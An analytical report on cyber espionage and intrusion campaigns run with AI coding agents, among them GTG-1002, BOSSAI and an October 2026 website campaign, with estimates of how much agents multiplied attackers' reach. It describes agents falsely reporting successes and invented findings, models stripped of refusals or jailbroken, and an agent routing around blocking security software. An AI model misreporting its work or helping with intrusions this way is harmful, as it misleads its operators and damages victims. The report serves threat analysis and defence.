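### An espionage group and its coding agent

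Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions.

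The group made use of the agents' memory, copying and parallel operation. Instances worked on several targets at once, and the harness divided each attack into small jobs for different instances. The agents kept notes on what they had found, so a campaign could stop and resume days later. Anthropic also saw signs that the group had passed its access to other human teams, and the notes would have made that handover easier.

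Anthropic estimates that people did 10% to 20% of the work. They chose the targets, approved each move from looking around to breaking in, and decided what to steal. If people do a share *h* of the work, each of them gets 1/*h* times as much done as they would alone, which here means 5 to 10 times. That assumes the agents' work was as good as the human work it replaced, which it often wasn't. Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything.

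The ratio of Claude's working time to human time was higher for single jobs. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person reviewed the result for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the review took 5 to 20 minutes. If longer jobs also took longer to review, one reviewer could keep roughly 18 to 30 such jobs going at once.

None of this shows that one person could have run the campaign. Anthropic calls the group well-resourced and professionally coordinated, but doesn't say how many members or agents it had. The security company ThreatDown attributes the campaign to "a single operator", which goes beyond what Anthropic reported. An earlier case is better evidence of what one person can do. Semafor's *Hackers use Anthropic’s AI in large-scale cybercrime attempt* (2025) reports that one hacker used Claude Code to extort at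 least 17 companies, though Anthropic says people directed that operation much more closely than the later campaign.

### Twelve agents that did not talk to each other

Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes one operator in Taiwan who built a system of 12 agents and aimed it at hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Some agents built and maintained the infrastructure, and others looked for weaknesses or attacked. Nine of the 12 were active during the investigation, according to Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026).

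BOSSAI's agents ran in parallel but cooperated very little. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that the agents didn't interact, and Radar Digital reports that the operator moved results and instructions between them by hand. Acronis writes that the agents worked together, but they did so only through the operator.

The operator's own time limits a system like this. If each agent needs *m* minutes of human attention per hour, one person can run at most 60/*m* agents. The operator could run all 12 agents if each needed 5 minutes an hour, but only four if each needed 15. BOSSAI's agents needed a lot of checking, because they reported weaknesses that didn't exist and recorded failed attempts as successes. The operator had also told them not to ask questions, so they passed over a Honduran military base that they judged out of scope.

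Many of these problems followed from refusals. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure, but Acronis says they resisted every request to find or exploit a weakness. Chinese models with published weights refused too, and some lectured the operator on the law. The operator had to fall back on local models altered to remove their refusals, and these were less capable and short of processing power. Refusals that are copied along with the model hindered this campaign, although they didn't stop it.

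Memory, in the form of reusable instructions, helped the operator carry procedures and details about targets from one campaign to the next, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). But the operator had left a server open to the internet with more than 90,000 files on it, including chat histories, stolen data and about 9 GB of logs. Acronis found the server and could see from the files how the whole operation worked.

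The confirmed damage was serious for the people affected. The system took case records from Taipei's emergency dispatch service, and a fire department's patient-care platform exposed heart readings and ambulance video. The system also collected about 206,800 residential phone records in Mexico.

More than one person may have been behind the break-in. On 16 November Taiwanese authorities said they were investigating three people, two of them in detention, on suspicion of using BOSSAI to steal records of cardiac arrests and sell them to funeral companies, which could then call the families. No court has convicted anyone, and the authorities haven't said which suspect did what. If the allegation is true, agents did the work of accomplices in the break-in, but the scheme still needed funeral companies willing to buy the records, and any of them could have gone to the police.

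### Agents that passed work on

A campaign against Taiwanese government systems in July 2026 used fewer agents than BOSSAI, but they cooperated more. The Israeli security company Dream reconstructed the campaign from an archive of the attackers' files. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that up to eight agents ran in parallel for four days. When one approach failed, the system assigned another agent to find an alternative. The attackers got into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

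Cooperation may explain why this campaign went faster than BOSSAI, but the two campaigns also differed in their models and targets. The targets also weren't well defended. A security executive quoted in TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* (2026) said the agents "invented nothing new" and that every confirmed path relied on familiar weaknesses.

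### A hundred websites for about $5,000

The clearest case of one person reaching many targets came in October 2026. In *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars*, Satter reported for Reuters that a Chinese-speaking criminal's agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites since 25 September and had succeeded at more than 100. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had been watching the operation through control panels that the criminal left exposed. The criminal wrote fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions, and the agents did almost everything else.

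The figures allow a rough estimate of what parallel operation added. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours, and the campaign had been running for about three weeks, or 500 hours. One agent working around the clock on one site at a time could have managed about 22 break-ins, even if every attempt succeeded. A hundred break-ins therefore required work on at least five sites at once. If failed attempts also took 23 hours each, as TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* suggests, the campaign was working on an average of about 55 sites at once.

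Fagerland estimated the cost at $5,000 in model use, or about $50 per successful break-in and $4 per site tried. Twenty-three hours of human work would cost $1,150 to $2,300 at the $50 to $100 an hour that Epoch AI assumes for a software engineer. A skilled intruder might need far less time, so the saving could be smaller. But at $50 per break-in, a small online shop that nobody would have spent days on becomes worth attacking.

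The extent of the harm is unclear. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the agents took. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the affected site held only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was still investigating. Two smaller businesses confirmed they had been victims, and the other companies didn't reply.

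Side by side, the three main campaigns look like this:

| | GTG-1002 | BOSSAI | October 2026 campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A group of unstated size | One, according to Acronis; three suspects | One |
| Agents | Not stated | 12, nine of them active | Not stated; at least five sites at once |
| Targets tried | About 30 organisations | Hundreds, in 11 countries | More than 1,200 websites |
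| Breaches | "A handful" | Universities and emergency services | More than 100, few confirmed by the victims |
| Work left to people | 10–20% of the effort | Assigning tasks, carrying results between agents | Short instructions, then almost nothing |
| Where agents failed | False and exaggerated findings | Refusals, false successes, skipped targets | No break-in at about nine sites in ten |

The October campaign is good evidence that one person can now work on more targets than before, and adapt to each of them. It is weaker evidence about harm, because some of the break-ins reached little more than product manuals, while a ransomware attack can stop a hospital from working. The number of break-ins, 100 in three weeks, still looks large next to the number of ransomware attacks. ThreatDown says that dozens of ransomware groups together have rarely managed more than a few hundred attacks a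 month.

An ordinary script can try one known flaw on thousands of machines, so agents add more when each machine needs a different way in. Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems* describes a campaign in which attackers scanned about 19,000 firewalls, picked out 240 that might be vulnerable and got into 24 of them, plus one internal server. The attackers had AI tools, but it isn't clear what they used them for.

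### Targets, victims and the agents' own reports

Headlines about these campaigns usually give the number of targets, which can be much larger than the number that lost data. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) reports that BOSSAI targeted organisations in 11 countries but collected data in three. In Thailand, its agents listed 489 targets at 45 universities and took data from three of those universities.

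Even a count of breaches can rest on the agents' own reports. In a campaign against a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations it hosted, an agent claimed to have reached millions of patient records. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* notes that the investigators, Malbear Labs, don't say whether they checked this claim with any victim, or whether all 13 organisations were breached. Given BOSSAI's false successes, claims like this need outside confirmation.

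What the attackers took is a better measure of harm. The security firm Gambit documented a series of break-ins by AI agents, reported in September 2026, in which 25 companies lost at least 600,000 credit card records. These break-ins involved a quarter as many companies as the October campaign but caused far more proven harm.

### Which campaigns come to light

Investigators found most of these campaigns because the attackers left a server unsecured. They obtained BOSSAI's logs, the October control panels and the telecom agent's transcripts this way. The DFIR Report (2026) also found an exposed server with more than 13,000 files, whose logs recorded over 900 successful break-ins in an AI-assisted campaign. Attackers who secure their own machines are probably underrepresented in these cases, and they may also be more capable.

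Reported cases are also skewed toward successful campaigns, because those make better news. Fagerland found about two dozen installations in malicious use, and the one that broke into 100 sites was the most prolific, so it isn't typical. Braincap describes a case from the security research group Unit 42 in which an agent worked alone through target lists in May 2026 and didn't break into anything. That case also came to light through its own open server.

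Anthropic's evidence is different because the company can see what its customers do, but not what people do with other models. It has reported many cases, and the malware index Malpedia attaches 37 labels for separate actors to Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. None of these collections can be used to calculate a rate, such as the share of criminals who use agents or the share of agent campaigns that succeed.

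The firms that publish the reports also have products to sell. Acronis (2026) advertises its security platform in the same press release that presents BOSSAI as a key finding, and Anthropic recommends AI for defence in its report. This gives little reason to doubt the basic facts, some of which have outside support. Reuters reviewed the October activity independently, and Taiwanese authorities are pursuing BOSSAI.

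The attack Dream reported may not have been fully autonomous, although its findings led to headlines calling it the first such attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry said the hackers behind AI-assisted attacks on its agencies in July had combined manual work with agents, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* (2026). Many security professionals who spoke to SC Media also stopped short of calling the attack fully autonomous.

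### Fraud and influence with invented people

Fraud and propaganda seem well suited to many agents, but there is less evidence of this than there is for intrusions. Trend Micro describes a Russian-speaking criminal known as "bandcampro" who used AI to create a persona, keep an online community going for five years and produce its content automatically, with the aim of stealing cryptocurrency. One person sustained what might otherwise have taken a staff of writers and moderators. There are no public figures for how many people the persona reached or how much they lost.

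Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.5 million posts with disputed or divisive content from suspicious accounts between January and July 2026, up 48% on a year earlier, according to UA.News' *Taiwan government network records 185.6 million cyberattacks in July*. The bureau warned about AI-generated content, but the figure doesn't separate posts by AI from posts by people. It also doesn't measure how many people read the posts, which matters because a million posts seen only by other fake accounts do less harm than one repeated by a popular newspaper.

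These cases fall well short of the scenario in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, a forecast published in *Science* in 2026. It warns of large groups of AI-run personas that remember past conversations, adjust to how people react and coordinate to make a view seem more popular than it is. Each of these abilities exists in some form, but that doesn't establish that a swarm would change many minds. An operation with measured reach would be much better evidence.

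### Have total attacks or losses risen?

If agents were multiplying harm across the economy, the increase should eventually appear in national totals, but so far those totals are hard to use. Taiwan's security bureau reported an average of 2.63 million attacks a day on key infrastructure in 2025, only 6% more than in 2024. At that volume, most of the "attacks" must be only attempts, many of them automatic probes that achieve nothing.

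UA.News reports 185.6 million attacks on the government's network in July 2026, but also an average of 2.58 million a day, which would total only about 80 million for the month. At least one figure is wrong or measures something else. The bureau says attacks rose sharply that month and thinks China may have been preparing to interfere in the November elections. Attacks could have risen for that reason without any use of AI agents.

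Loss figures would be more useful than counts of attempts, especially if they recorded how many people took part in each crime. Without that number, a rise in losses could come from more criminals, richer victims or more productive attackers, and only the last would support the claim about amplification.

### Whether defenders are keeping up

According to CPO Magazine, Dream argues that the cost of a competent attack has fallen sharply while the cost of defence has not. The $50 break-ins fit the claim about attacks, but the claim about defence is an assertion by a company that sells it, and good measurements of what automated defence saves are hard to find.

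Defenders use the same tools. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to analyse the GTG-1002 data, and spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them. Existing protections also stop some attacks. In the telecom case, security software blocked at least two of the agent's attempts, but the agent changed its approach each time without help from its operator.

Customers have little time to install a security patch. In one campaign that Help Net Security describes, a working public exploit appeared the day after the software's makers released their patch, and attackers adapted it. Customers had about a day to update.

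Many customers take much longer. The telecom agent got in through a flaw that Cisco had fixed in August, then used two others that had been in the public catalogue of flaws since 2013 and 2020. It also claimed to have reached the patient records through a database that still had its default password.
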